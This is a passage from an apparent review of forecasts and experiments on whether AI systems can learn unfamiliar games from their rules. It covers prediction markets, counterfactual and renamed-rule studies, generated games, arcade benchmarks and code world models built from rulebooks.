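In the same dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which a model released in early 2025 could play board games and some video games "decently on the first try". He later explained that he wrote it to find out how each piece of evidence would change the other participants' forecasts, and that it was not his own median forecast. At each stage he asked for their probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The board-game stage raised Cotra's probability from 37% to 50%, Kokotajlo's from 65% to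 70%, and Erdil's from 12% to 15%.

Erdil's small change looks odd next to his answer about the shooter. The likely explanation is that Kokotajlo's scenario did not say how much the games differed from what the model was trained on. One participant raised this point, and another assumed the games were mostly similar to ones the model had already seen. Decent play at a familiar kind of game gave Erdil little reason to change his view of AI, but it would have been strong evidence if the kind of game were unfamiliar.

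Peter Barnett turned Cotra's thought experiment into a Manifold market, *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*. The market would resolve "yes" if, before 2026, an AI reached human-level performance at a type of video game it had never played, after an hour in the game. Barnett promised to follow the spirit of Cotra's example and, in doubtful cases, to ask three people who knew the game and go with the majority.

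The market's terms are stricter than the original's in one way and looser in others. "Decent" became "human level", which is probably stricter, although Barnett did not say whether the human would also have had only an hour. The AI no longer needed to have trained on video games, so an ordinary language model qualified. In March 2025 Barnett confirmed that a single new type of game was enough. A system that did well at Civilization and then got stuck at StarCraft would still count, provided that both types were new to it. A single success is much weaker evidence of the general ability to learn that Cotra asked about.

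The price on Manifold was 39% on 16 April 2025, with 52 traders. Anthropic's Claude had recently been playing Pokémon in public, and one trader thought that others were reading too much into it. By 12 July the price had fallen to 26%, with 56 traders. The shorter time remaining could explain most of that fall. If traders had believed in April that the event was equally likely to happen in any remaining month, the same belief would have given 28% in July. Both copies date from before the deadline, so neither includes Barnett's decision.

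Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, later returned to games in *hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August post grading predictions made that January. One was a roughly 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without tuning and with only a general-purpose harness. The post counts this as achieved, since Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours. Another was a roughly 20% chance that an AI would match the win rate of a top player with 50 hours' experience at Slay the Spire 2, a computer card game, without having trained on guides to it. The post did not count this as achieved. By August the agents in one project, using a harness built for the series, had won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder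 setting.

The same post proposes measuring learning speed by computation instead of hours. It estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a frontier model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ per token (a word or piece of a word). One second of the child's play would then use as much computation as 2,500 tokens, and by this measure Claude learns Pokémon more efficiently than the child. The conclusion depends heavily on the figure for the brain, which is a rough guess. Barnett's one-hour limit requires no such guess, but it does not specify how fast a model may run within the hour.

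### Randomly selected games in 2028

Scott Alexander chose a broader test in Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer*. The AI has to succeed at a wide variety of computer games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Its programmers may spend days, but not months, connecting it to a game. Without practice, it must play at least as well as an amateur who has also had none, which Alexander notes might be very badly. It must then improve at least about a tenth as fast as the amateur. The AI has to meet this standard more than half of the time.

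This question resembles the random-game milestone in the 2016 expert survey, whose median was also 2028. Alexander gives no reason for asking it, but a second market of his suggests one. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists his markets, includes a version in which the AI may first train by playing against itself. On 10 June 2026 that version stood at 65% and the version without practice at 43%. Traders therefore thought AI was considerably more likely to master a random game through training than to cope with one without practice.

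The price of the no-practice market has fallen steadily. The last column of this table shows what the price would have been if traders had always seen a 3% chance per month of success, with the verdict at the start of 2028:

| Date | Page | Traders | Price | With 3% per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Manifold | 396 | 65% | 66% |
| 17 May 2025 | Manifold | 463 | 60% | 62% |
| 8 March 2026 | Manifold | 539 | 51% | 49% |
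| 19 April 2026 | Manifold | 551 | 47% | 46% |
| 10 June 2026 | Accrue | 553 | 43% | 43% |

For example, about 35 months remained at the end of January 2025, and $1 - 0.97^{35} \approx 0.66$. The two columns never differ by more than two points. The price therefore fell about as much as it should have if traders learned nothing except that another month had passed without success, so the fall doesn't show that they came to think AI was progressing more slowly. This is still a little surprising, because one trader had expected the price to jump when GPT-5 came out, but the next dated price after its release in August 2025 was lower.

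The deadline of the start of 2028 is an interpretation of the market's title. A trader on Manifold complained that a system developed in December 2028 would make the title true but miss the deadline. Another replied that all of Alexander's five-year questions work this way.

Much of the discussion concerns games that don't wait for the player. At 30 frames per second, a new image appears about every 33 milliseconds, so a model that needs seconds to answer is responding to a scene that has already changed. The longest comment making this argument came from an account that identifies itself as three Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which put the probability at 30% to 40%. An optimist replied to the general worry about speed that a small, fast model might soon be nearly as capable as the large ones, which he thought could already match amateurs at random games if reaction time didn't matter. Alexander's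 conditions don't say whether the game may pause while the AI thinks, which would probably decide the result in a shooter but make no difference in a turn-based game.

Traders also disputed whether the harness may pass on the exact coordinates of every enemy, or even aim the gun. One pointed to Claude managing much of RollerCoaster Tycoon, in which the player builds an amusement park. Another objected that Claude had needed a custom interface to collect the data and still couldn't reason about two-dimensional space. Such an interface might take only days to program, so the conditions seem to allow it. People disagreed about Pokémon for the same reason. One trader on Manifold dismissed it because it is turn-based and the models had a lot of help from their harnesses, while another noted that the help might not be cheating under Alexander's wording.

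Traders also asked whom the AI has to match and on which games. A seven-year-old and an adult with thousands of hours in similar games are both amateurs with no practice at a new one. Whether the AI succeeds "over 50% of the time" also depends on which games are sampled. One trader suspected that about half of the games on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, are visual novels with little gameplay. If so, a sample from Steam would be much easier than an even mix of shooters, strategy games and flight simulators.

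Others asked how to measure the rate of improvement. The Go and chess program AlphaZero caught up with the best chess software in four hours, but it played an enormous number of games in that time. Traders who discussed this mostly thought that Alexander would not accept many copies practicing in parallel, because this market, unlike his other one, allows no practice.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Metaculus has a widely cited question about when the first "weakly general AI" will be public knowledge. To qualify, a single system must learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, from only the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours' worth of play. The same system must also pass a conversation test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test.

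Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for programs that learn by trial and error because random play almost never scores. The player explores an underground pyramid and must climb down ladders, cross gaps and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. Human players see a key and guess that they should fetch it.

The condition includes no human baseline, and 100 hours is far more practice than any of the markets above allow. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a model that remembers walkthroughs of the game has learned from the screen alone. This problem hardly existed for the learning programs of the time, but a current language model has probably read such walkthroughs.

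When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus forecast was that the full question would resolve on 18 October 2025. One trader bet against this because of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system. The game does seem to have been the last task left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, judged that only the Atari condition remained. This second-hand summary credits the three other achievements to three different models, while the question requires one system to do everything. If Mollick is right about the other conditions, the forecast date for weakly general AI had come to depend largely on when a system would meet the Atari condition.

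Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in* (2021), a separate question, sets a much shorter limit of less than 30 minutes. In a copy of the page from 13 March 2025, the median forecast was June 2025, from 59 forecasters. By 5 November the median was 29 April 2026, from 62 forecasters, a shift of ten months in less than eight. The March forecast put a 25% chance on dates up to July 2024, which had already passed. Some forecasters had probably not updated their answers for a long time, which makes the median less informative.

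In November the site also listed forecasts for two puzzle games. The median date for an AI agent to win Portal 2 on its first run was May 2029, from 18 forecasters. For The Talos Principle, where the AI has to reach the main ending without being told that this is the goal, the median was July 2036, from only seven forecasters. The gap fits the idea that working out the goal is a large part of the difficulty, but the games differ in other ways and the second forecast comes from few people.

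### Judging a rule instead of playing by it

At the end of 2025, Ren and Khoja gave a 40% chance in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* that by the end of 2026 an AI would be able to tell very reliably, from video, whether a chess player had broken the touch-move rule. This rule requires a player who deliberately touches a piece to move it if a legal move exists. Ren and Khoja adapted the question from one on Manifold and changed the year. They wrote their list of forecasts to replace "AI is going to change everything" with predictions that others could dispute.

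Richard Ren and Adam Khoja, who work at an organization that builds AI benchmarks, set an unusually exact standard. Testers or the public must first have had ample opportunity to search for videos of real games that the system gets wrong. The system must be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules, miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, and give reasonable justifications in more than 90% of cases people find ambiguous.

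To be 95% confident that a system's true miss rate is below the 1% limit, a tester would need about 300 blatant violations on video, all correctly identified. A system that misses exactly 1% of such violations would catch all 300 about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Violations this blatant are probably rare in recorded games.

The question tests whether a system can interpret video, not whether it can learn rules, since any current language model can state the touch-move rule. The system has to notice a brief contact between a finger and a piece, perhaps behind an arm, and decide whether it was deliberate. Ren and Khoja were fairly confident about playing strength, giving 80% to a general language model beating one of the world's best grandmasters at chess by the end of 2028. The video feed in Carlini's question creates a similar problem, because an AI at a family table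 has to see what the other players do before it can apply any rule.

### The conditions side by side

| Forecast | Are the rules supplied? | Preparation allowed | Standard to reach | Deadline | Latest dated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family board games | Yes | No practice, and no tuning on the game by a human | A casual player with several hours in the game | "By 2027" and "by 2030" | 51% and 77% (30 October 2025) |
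| A new type of video game | Not required | One hour in the game | Human level, in one new type | End of 2025 | 26% (12 July 2025) |
| Random computer games | Not mentioned | No practice; days to connect the AI | An amateur without practice, in over half of the games | Probably the start of 2028 | 43% (10 June 2026) |
| Montezuma's Revenge, within "weakly general AI" | No | Less than 100 hours of play | All 24 rooms | None; forecasters give a date | No dated copy; the median was once 18 October 2025 |
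| Touch-move in chess | A well-known rule | No limit stated | A careful person who knows the rules | End of 2026 | 40% (30 December 2025) |

Only the board-game question is about learning a game from its written rules, and it has by far the thinnest market. Hundreds of traders helped to set Alexander's 43%, but it is a poor substitute because the two questions could easily have different answers. A system that writes a program from a rulebook and searches for moves could beat a family at a board game but be useless in a shooter. A fast system trained on thousands of video games might do well in the shooter but be unable to follow a trade in Monopoly.

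## Tests that separate using rules from remembering games

Carlini's question about family games would let a system pass by playing Monopoly from memory. The best early evidence that language models could play games had the same weakness. In 2023 and 2024, general-purpose models played passable chess, although nobody had designed them for it. But the web contains millions of chess games, so the models might have learned either the rules or only which moves usually follow which. Both kinds of knowledge lead to the same moves in a common opening.

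### Chess with the knights and bishops swapped

Researchers can test whether a model is using rules or remembering games by changing a condition that normally holds in familiar games. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks, including chess and the card game SET. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who worked with Atari manuals.) Each task had an ordinary version and a *counterfactual* version, which required the same reasoning under a changed condition. For example, the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in other bases.

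In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. In the counterfactual version, the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. White often begins an ordinary game by moving a knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, that move is illegal because g1 holds a bishop and the nearest knight, on f1, cannot reach f3. That knight can move to e3 or g3, which no knight can reach on the first move of ordinary chess. The pieces still move in the usual way, so anyone who knows how a knight moves can work this out.

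In SET, three cards form a set if their color, shape, shading and number of symbols are each the same on all three cards or different on all three. The model had to find the card that completed a set. The counterfactual version reversed the rule for the number of symbols, so that two cards had to match and the third had to differ.

A model could fail the changed tasks just because it overlooked the change. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task, such as where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly but still did worse on the changed tasks than on the usual ones. GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 also scored lower on the changed tasks. Most scores on those tasks were better than chance, so Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some general reasoning with procedures that worked only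 under the usual conditions.

The addition results suggest that familiarity with a base mattered. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the others, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

People might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could cope given enough time, but they did not test any people. All four models are now obsolete. Two years later, in the experiment described in the first section, GPT-5 still proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar chess positions. That experiment changed the positions but not the rules, so it doesn't repeat the swap, but it suggests that familiarity still affected rule following in 2025.

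### Changing, renaming and inventing games

Changing the rules of a known game may make it harder, so a lower score on the changed game does not by itself show that a model was relying on memory. The changed game may also be familiar to the models. The swapped arrangement of knights and bishops is one of the starting positions of Chess960, an established chess variant, so the models may have read about it.

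*Obfuscation* keeps a game's rules but renames its pieces, actions or terms, so a model can't use a word like "rook" to guess how a piece moves. The game's structure stays the same, however, and a model may still recognize chess from an eight-by-eight board with six kinds of piece. Renaming also makes the text harder to read, so a model could do worse because it confused two meaningless labels.

A newly invented game such as hexfolk avoids direct contamination, even if it borrows from existing games, but it has no experienced opponents and no record of how well people play it. The tester has to supply an opponent, so the model's score depends on how good that opponent is.

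### Following rules written in logic

The most detailed study of obfuscation, by Świechowski and colleagues in February 2026, uses Game Description Language, the logical notation that general game-playing programs read. They downloaded their 35 games from public collections, so the models may well have seen the descriptions in training. They asked the models to give the position after a single move, list every legal move, give the position after a series of supplied moves, and choose their own series of legal moves and give the resulting position. They checked the answers with an exact interpreter for the language.

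Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest of the four models. It got the next position entirely right 96% of the time and listed exactly the legal moves 84% of the time. Its final position was right 73% of the time after five supplied moves and 65% of the time after five moves it chose itself. On that last task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47%, the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 10%.

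A player can make a legal move without being able to list every one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the exact list of legal moves in only 15% of positions. But when it chose five moves itself, its average overlap with the correct final position was 0.915. Any illegal move reduced the overlap for that attempt to zero, so at least 91% of its attempts contained only legal moves. These were opening moves in chess, which are among the most familiar moves in any game, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do in a new game.

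For series of supplied moves, the share of final positions that were entirely right changed with the number of moves as follows:

| Model | 1 move | 3 moves | 5 moves | 7 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 80% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 63% | 59% | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35% | 38% | 39% | 37% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 9% | 13% | 13% | 1% |

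Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% on single moves when the prompt included the current position but 86% here, where it had to derive the starting position from the rules. If it then had an independent 96% chance of handling each further move, it would be right about 58% of the time after ten moves. It did better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few games.

In two small versions of checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro got every next position right when it was given the current one, but almost none when it started from the rules, even after one move. The rules list both black and white squares in the starting position, but only the black squares carry over to later positions. Models tended to keep the white squares too. No piece moves on a white square, so this mistake would hardly affect play, yet these two games lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's one-move average by almost six points.

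Scores on another game, battlebrushes, give a misleading impression of its difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were right 90% of the time after one move, 5% after two, 30% after five and 90% after ten. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the 30% to complex interactions that amplify early errors, but elsewhere they report that the model repeatedly misplaced brackets in this game while identifying all the relevant facts. Misplaced brackets fit the scores better. The average overlap after five moves was also exactly 0.30, which means that every answer was either perfect or scored zero, and answers that the checking program could not read scored zero.

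Models also made errors by not following the rules as written. In battlebrushes, pieces move only along rows and columns, but models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. In a trading game called farmers, the description left out two common-sense rules, under which a player who acquires one kind of goods loses any other kind. The models applied the missing rules anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omissions. In ordinary play this would be a sensible correction, but in a game with deliberately odd rules the same habit would make a model play a more normal game than the one described.

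Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell most clearly as the rules in a game's description depended on one another in longer chains (correlation −0.53), whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell most clearly with the number of rules (−0.60). These correlations are only a rough guide because there were 35 games, many of them variants of one another.

Llama's low scores may partly reflect poor *elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, notes and settings. The prompts required the answer alone. Llama 3.3, unlike the other three models, does not write separate reasoning before it answers, so it had to write out a complete position without any intermediate steps.

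### What happened when the names changed

Świechowski and colleagues renamed everything except the keywords of the language, in three ways. The word "cell" became "term12", "openvessel" or "AoinIj6". With numbered terms, the rule from the 3-by-4 game that puts a player's mark in the chosen square might look like this:

```
(<= (next (term12 ?term1 ?term2 ?term3))
    (does ?term3 (term4 ?term1 ?term2)))
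```

It has the same logical meaning as before, and a general game player would handle it equally well. The language models did not. The table gives the share of positions that were entirely right after five supplied moves:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered terms | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
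| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from renaming mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the difference was not statistically significant. But GPT-OSS lost at least about four fifths of its accuracy under every renaming. The evidence that models can follow rules without familiar words therefore comes mainly from the Gemini models.

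All three renamings removed the familiar words but lowered scores by different amounts, so part of the drop comes from the new names. Unrelated words did the most damage, probably because a word like "openvessel" has its own meaning, which the model must ignore. Numbered terms have no such meaning but look alike and are easy to mix up, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better with random strings. The whole drop therefore can't be taken as the share of the original score that depended on memory.

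The names mattered more in longer games. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 9 points worse than with the original names after one move and 18 points worse after ten. It still followed chess under random names correctly for five moves in 55% of cases, compared with 65% under the usual names. A model that was only reciting chess from memory could not have done this, although it might still have recognized the game from its structure.

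### Games written by a language model

None of the tasks above required good play. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured playing strength at two-player games that OpenAI's o1 had invented. The model wrote 1,000 rulebooks, along with a program to run each game and a description of what each move means, for a total of $1,162.

Verma and colleagues then discarded most of the games, removing any that had too many possible moves, crashed, or ran longer than 100 moves or an hour and a half in a trial with GPT-4o-mini. The remaining games are therefore short and easy to program. Games about choosing and combining numbers rose from 20% of the collection to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%.

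For each remaining game, they trained an opponent by reinforcement learning. It trained for a million steps, first against a random player and then against earlier copies of itself. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the opponent tried random moves less often as training went on. In the actual matches, it also simulated 100 games from the current position before each move and chose the move with the best results.

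The researchers saved four copies of each opponent at different stages of training, had the copies play one another, and found the most lopsided pairing. They kept the game only if the better copy won more than 80% of the time, and used the weaker copy as the language models' opponent. This was meant to ensure a good player could beat the opponent consistently. In the 126 games that passed, the better copies won 91% of the time on average.

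One of these games, Isolation, shows why such a guarantee matters. Players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already claimed. The player who makes the last move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. A language model that moves second can therefore win only if its opponent makes a mistake.

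As in the 3-by-4 game, the rules give no hint of this symmetrical strategy. Isolation isn't entirely new either, because it is equivalent to Dawson's chess, which mathematicians have analyzed for decades. A model could therefore know the strategy from its training data without having seen o1's rulebook.

Each language model played 30 rounds of every game. The prompt included the rules, the position and a list of the legal moves, and if the model replied with a move that was not on the list, the harness asked again. The average win rates fall into two clear groups:

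| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The models in the lower three rows are *reasoning models*, trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering. They won three to five times as often as the others. Every model had the same rulebooks and lists of moves, so the difference more plausibly comes from better play than from better access to the rules. Most of GPT-4o's failures were ordinary defeats by its opponent, and only a small share came from invalid moves.

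A game called Cross Over shows what went wrong for o1. Each side moves pieces along a track and tries to reach the opponent's territory or capture all the opponent's pieces. o1 advanced a piece to a square where the opponent could take it, took a piece in return, and left its own end of the track undefended. One of its pieces never moved. Every move was legal, and the exchange looked even until the opponent reached o1's territory.

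A win rate of 36% is hard to judge. Verma and colleagues tested no people, so a person who had just read the rules might have won more or less often. They also give no win rate for random moves, so it is unclear whether the other models' 7% to 10% was better than chance. The language models also played without practice against an opponent that had practiced each game for a million steps.

o1 also had the best score on games it had written itself, which might look like an unfair advantage. The evidence for one is weak, because DeepSeek-R1 came within four points and the margins of error are larger than that. A more serious question is whether the programs match the rulebooks. The researchers checked ten by hand and found all ten correct, but ten out of ten is compatible with faults in as many as a quarter of the games.

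When Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o write the games instead, only 10 of 1,000 passed the same checks, and 8 of those were near-copies of tic-tac-toe. They argue that better models will write better games, so the test can get harder as the players improve. Comparing two models supports this but doesn't establish it. Games from a new generator would also still need opponents of known strength.

### Arcade games with the rules in English

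*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple two-dimensional arcade games. Software translated the formal rules into sentences such as "If the avatar touches a key, the key disappears and the avatar obtains it." At each step the model received these rules, a map of the level made of text characters, and the available actions. It replied with one action and did not see its earlier moves.

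GPT-4o-mini attempted 540 levels of 118 games twice each. It won about 10% of its attempts and never won on 477 levels. Only half of its actions had any useful effect. The rest included walking into walls and stepping back and forth, perhaps partly because the harness did not include the model's recent actions in its prompt. Li and colleagues also tested adding a short history, but it did not significantly improve the results.

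They then compared nine language models on six of the games. This table gives the win rates of three of them, along with olets, a search program that once won a general video game playing competition:

| Player | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Zelda | Sokoban, generated levels | Sokoban, human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 72% | 52% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 64% | 56% | 24% |
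| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 76% | 68% | 4% |
| olets | 100% | 56% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0% |

The two Sokoban columns separate rule following from playing strength especially well. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, cannot pull them, and can ruin a level by pushing a box into a corner. Both sets of levels have the same rules and similar sizes, but the human-designed ones need much longer plans. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 68% to 4% on the human-designed levels. Since the rules are the same, the drop must come mainly from the planning. Even olets, which tries out moves in the game engine and so cannot misread a rule, won none of the human-designed levels.

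Each percentage comes from 25 attempts, five on each of five levels, so 4% is a single win. Zelda, Sokoban and Boulder Dash are modeled on famous games that the models have certainly read about. Unfamiliarity alone therefore cannot explain the poor results on some of them, and the good results on others are weak evidence of how the models would handle rules they had never seen.

### Predicting a game is not playing it

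Collins and colleagues used unfamiliar games, but asked only for judgments made before any play. More than 450 people took part. About 20 people judged each of the 121 games for fairness, and about 20 others judged each for fun. To measure fairness, the researchers combined the estimated chance of a draw with the estimated chance that the first player would win if there were no draw. This gave an expected result between −1 (a certain loss for the first player) and 1 (a certain win). For example, if the chance of a draw is 50% and the first player has a 60% chance of winning otherwise, the first player wins 30% of the time and loses 20% of the time, so the expected result is 0.1.

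Reasoning models came closer than other language models to people's judgments of fairness, and some matched people almost as closely as one half of the participants matched the other. But GPT-5's judgments were closer than o3's to the result of best play and further from people's, because people who have only just read the rules make mistakes about who is winning. Forecasts of human-like play could therefore favor different models than forecasts of strong play.

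More advanced models did not consistently agree better with people about how fun games were, a judgment for which the researchers let everyone define fun as they liked. In one game, people split into two groups, one that expected to enjoy it and one that did not, and most models failed to reproduce the split.

GPT-4, answering without reasoning, correctly predicted the result of best play in 60% of the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could estimate it. Simulating games between two players who moved at random was correct 57% of the time. The ordinary Monte Carlo tree search used in general game-playing programs was correct 91% of the time, and GPT-5 88%. In these small games, a simple program with the exact rules predicted results at least as well as the strongest language model tested.

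A model can correctly predict whether a game is fair without being able to find a good move. For example, one can prove that the second player never has a guaranteed win in an ordinary game of making a line. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, because an extra mark never hurts. This proof doesn't identify any good moves. When the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they found that it simulated play in only some cases and more often relied on other methods, such as analogies with known games. Such methods can identify a lopsided game, but they can't be used to choose a move partway through it.

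### Why a chess ranking does not transfer

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, runs Game Arena, where language models play one another at familiar games such as chess and poker. Such rankings are a reasonable measure of how the models compare at those games, but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, because every model has been trained on text about chess and poker strategy and some developers may have trained specifically on these games. The small chess model of Bhaskar and colleagues is an extreme case of game-specific training.

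Even without special training, models can rank differently from game to game, so a test on chess alone may not show which model will do better on another game. Świechowski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the legal moves exactly in 15% of chess positions, while GPT-OSS 120B did so in none. GPT-OSS did better than Gemini on platformJumpers (80% to 10%) and on a version of Othello (85% to 45%).

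A ranking also compares models only with each other. The top model may still lose to a casual human player, so a forecast about human-level play needs a comparison with people.

### Which models the tests leave out

The renaming experiments are good evidence that language models do more than recite games they have read about. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its accuracy when every familiar word was removed. But it still didn't follow rules reliably. After only ten moves, it got the position wrong in three out of ten games, and most board games last longer. Some of those errors were harmless or came from formatting, so the rate of errors that would spoil a game is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

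Weak play was the bigger problem. Even with the legal moves listed for them, the best models lost or drew almost two thirds of their games against opponents that other programs beat easily. Models were improving quickly, though. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the win rate rose from 12% to 96% on Escape and from 0% to 68% on the generated Sokoban levels.

That pace makes the choice of models a serious limitation. The generated games have results only up to o1, and the logic study stops at Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 judged games but did not play them. The newest model in the arcade comparison is Gemini 3 Flash, and none of these tests includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which the newer benchmarks in the first section covered. Cost is one likely reason, because o1's 3,780 generated games cost $2,547 to run. The results therefore show what went wrong for models up to about the end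 of 2025, but not how often newer models fail in the same ways.

The tests also required the language model to track the position or choose the move by reasoning in text, without writing a program to list the legal moves or try out a plan. Carlini's definition of an AI system allows it to write such programs, so a model could fail many of these tests and still be part of a system that meets his conditions.

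## 2025 and 2026: turning a rulebook into a program

A language model that has read a rulebook can write a *code world model*, a program that lists the legal moves in any position and computes what each one does. A search algorithm then uses the program to choose moves, so the language model doesn't have to choose them itself. The general game players of the 2000s divided the work in much the same way, except that a person translated the English rules into logic for them. Stanford HAI's *Wolfgang Lehrach* (2026), the abstract of a talk by one of the researchers behind the method, gives the reason for using a program: language models that choose their moves directly often play illegally and plan poorly.

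### From rules to a tested program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a player for two-person games. It handles a new game in five steps:

1. A random player plays five games on the real game software. The record of each game, called a *trajectory*, lists every position, the legal moves, the move made and the scores.
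2. Gemini receives the rules in English together with these records. It writes a Python program with a fixed set of functions, which return such things as the legal moves, the next position and the scores.
3. Software turns every recorded move into tests. A test runs the program on the recorded position and move, and fails if the program crashes or its answer differs from the record.
4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the program and the error message and writes a corrected version. The system keeps many versions and mostly repairs those that pass many tests or have had few repairs so far. It stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 calls to Gemini.
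5. In the match itself, Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations on the finished program before each move.

According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), the search can start without any training, as long as the program has the rules right. For the five games without hidden information, Gemini needed between 2 and 17 calls on average, depending on the game, to write a program that passed every test.

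The five recorded games give the system more help than a rulebook does, because somebody must already have working software for the game to produce them. Without it, as with a new board game from a shop, people would have to play random games by hand and record every position in a format the tests can use.

### The small game as a program

For the 3-by-4 game in which three in a row loses, a code world model can be very short:

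```
LINES = the 14 ways to pick three adjacent squares in a line

start():
    return an empty 3-by-4 board, with X to move

legal_moves(state):
    return every empty square

result(state, square):
    put the current player's mark on square
    make it the other player's turn

is_over(state):
    return true if a line has three equal marks or the board is full

winner(state):
    if a line has three equal marks:
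        return the player who did not make it
    return nobody
```

Suppose that the model copies the last function from ordinary tic-tac-toe, so that it returns the player who made the line. In one of the recorded games, O plays c1 in the position from the first section and completes the diagonal a3, b2, c1. The test for that move fails:

```
move:     O plays c1
record:   game over, X wins
program:  game over, O wins
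```

The model receives this mismatch and can correct the function. Every recorded game that ends with a line reveals the error, so the error is very unlikely to remain after testing.

Suppose the model gets this rule right but counts a full board as a win for whoever moved last, instead of a draw. Only a game that fills the board without making a line can expose this error. There are 924 ways to fill the board with six X's and six O's, and only 28 of them contain no line, so about 3% of random games end in a draw. If a draw has probability $r$ in each game, the chance that $N$ random games include no draws is $(1-r)^N$. For five games, this is $0.97^5$, so the faulty program has about an 86% chance of passing every test. O always fills the last square, so a search that plays X with this program gives a draw and a loss the same value, and may lose a game it could have drawn.

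Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this problem in a larger game, a 5-by-5 chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues had also used. He added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between players that use search. He then gave GPT-5.4-mini the rules without the tiebreak and records of about 40 random games, and repeated this 20 times.

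Nine of the 20 programs passed every test because the tiebreak had not decided any of their recorded games. (The formula predicts about seven.) Paired with tree search, these nine programs scored 34.5% against the same search using the true rules, where an equal player would score about 50%. In ten other cases, the records included a game decided by the tiebreak. The tests caught the omission every time, but the model never repaired the program within the five attempts allowed. When the rules text included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored 47%.

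Aguilar Martín concludes that the model translated the rules it was given but did not infer the missing one. Repair from trajectories therefore seems to work well for a misread rule, which the model can look up again, and badly for a rule that the text omits. However, he had to construct his example deliberately. When he tried six other extra rules in two games, the ones that random play rarely triggered also had little effect on good play. A few dozen random games are therefore probably an adequate test for most rules in small games.

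Lehrach and colleagues also checked their programs on 10,000 moves from 100 further games, in which some of the players used search and so reached positions that random play seldom does. The programs made no errors on four of the five games without hidden information, and were right 99.93% of the time on the fifth, backgammon.

### What the player cannot see

Tree search starts from the current position, which a card player doesn't fully know. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write an extra function that takes everything a player has seen and done and returns one possible history of the game, including hidden events such as the deal. The search calls this function repeatedly, simulates play from the positions these histories lead to, and combines the results.

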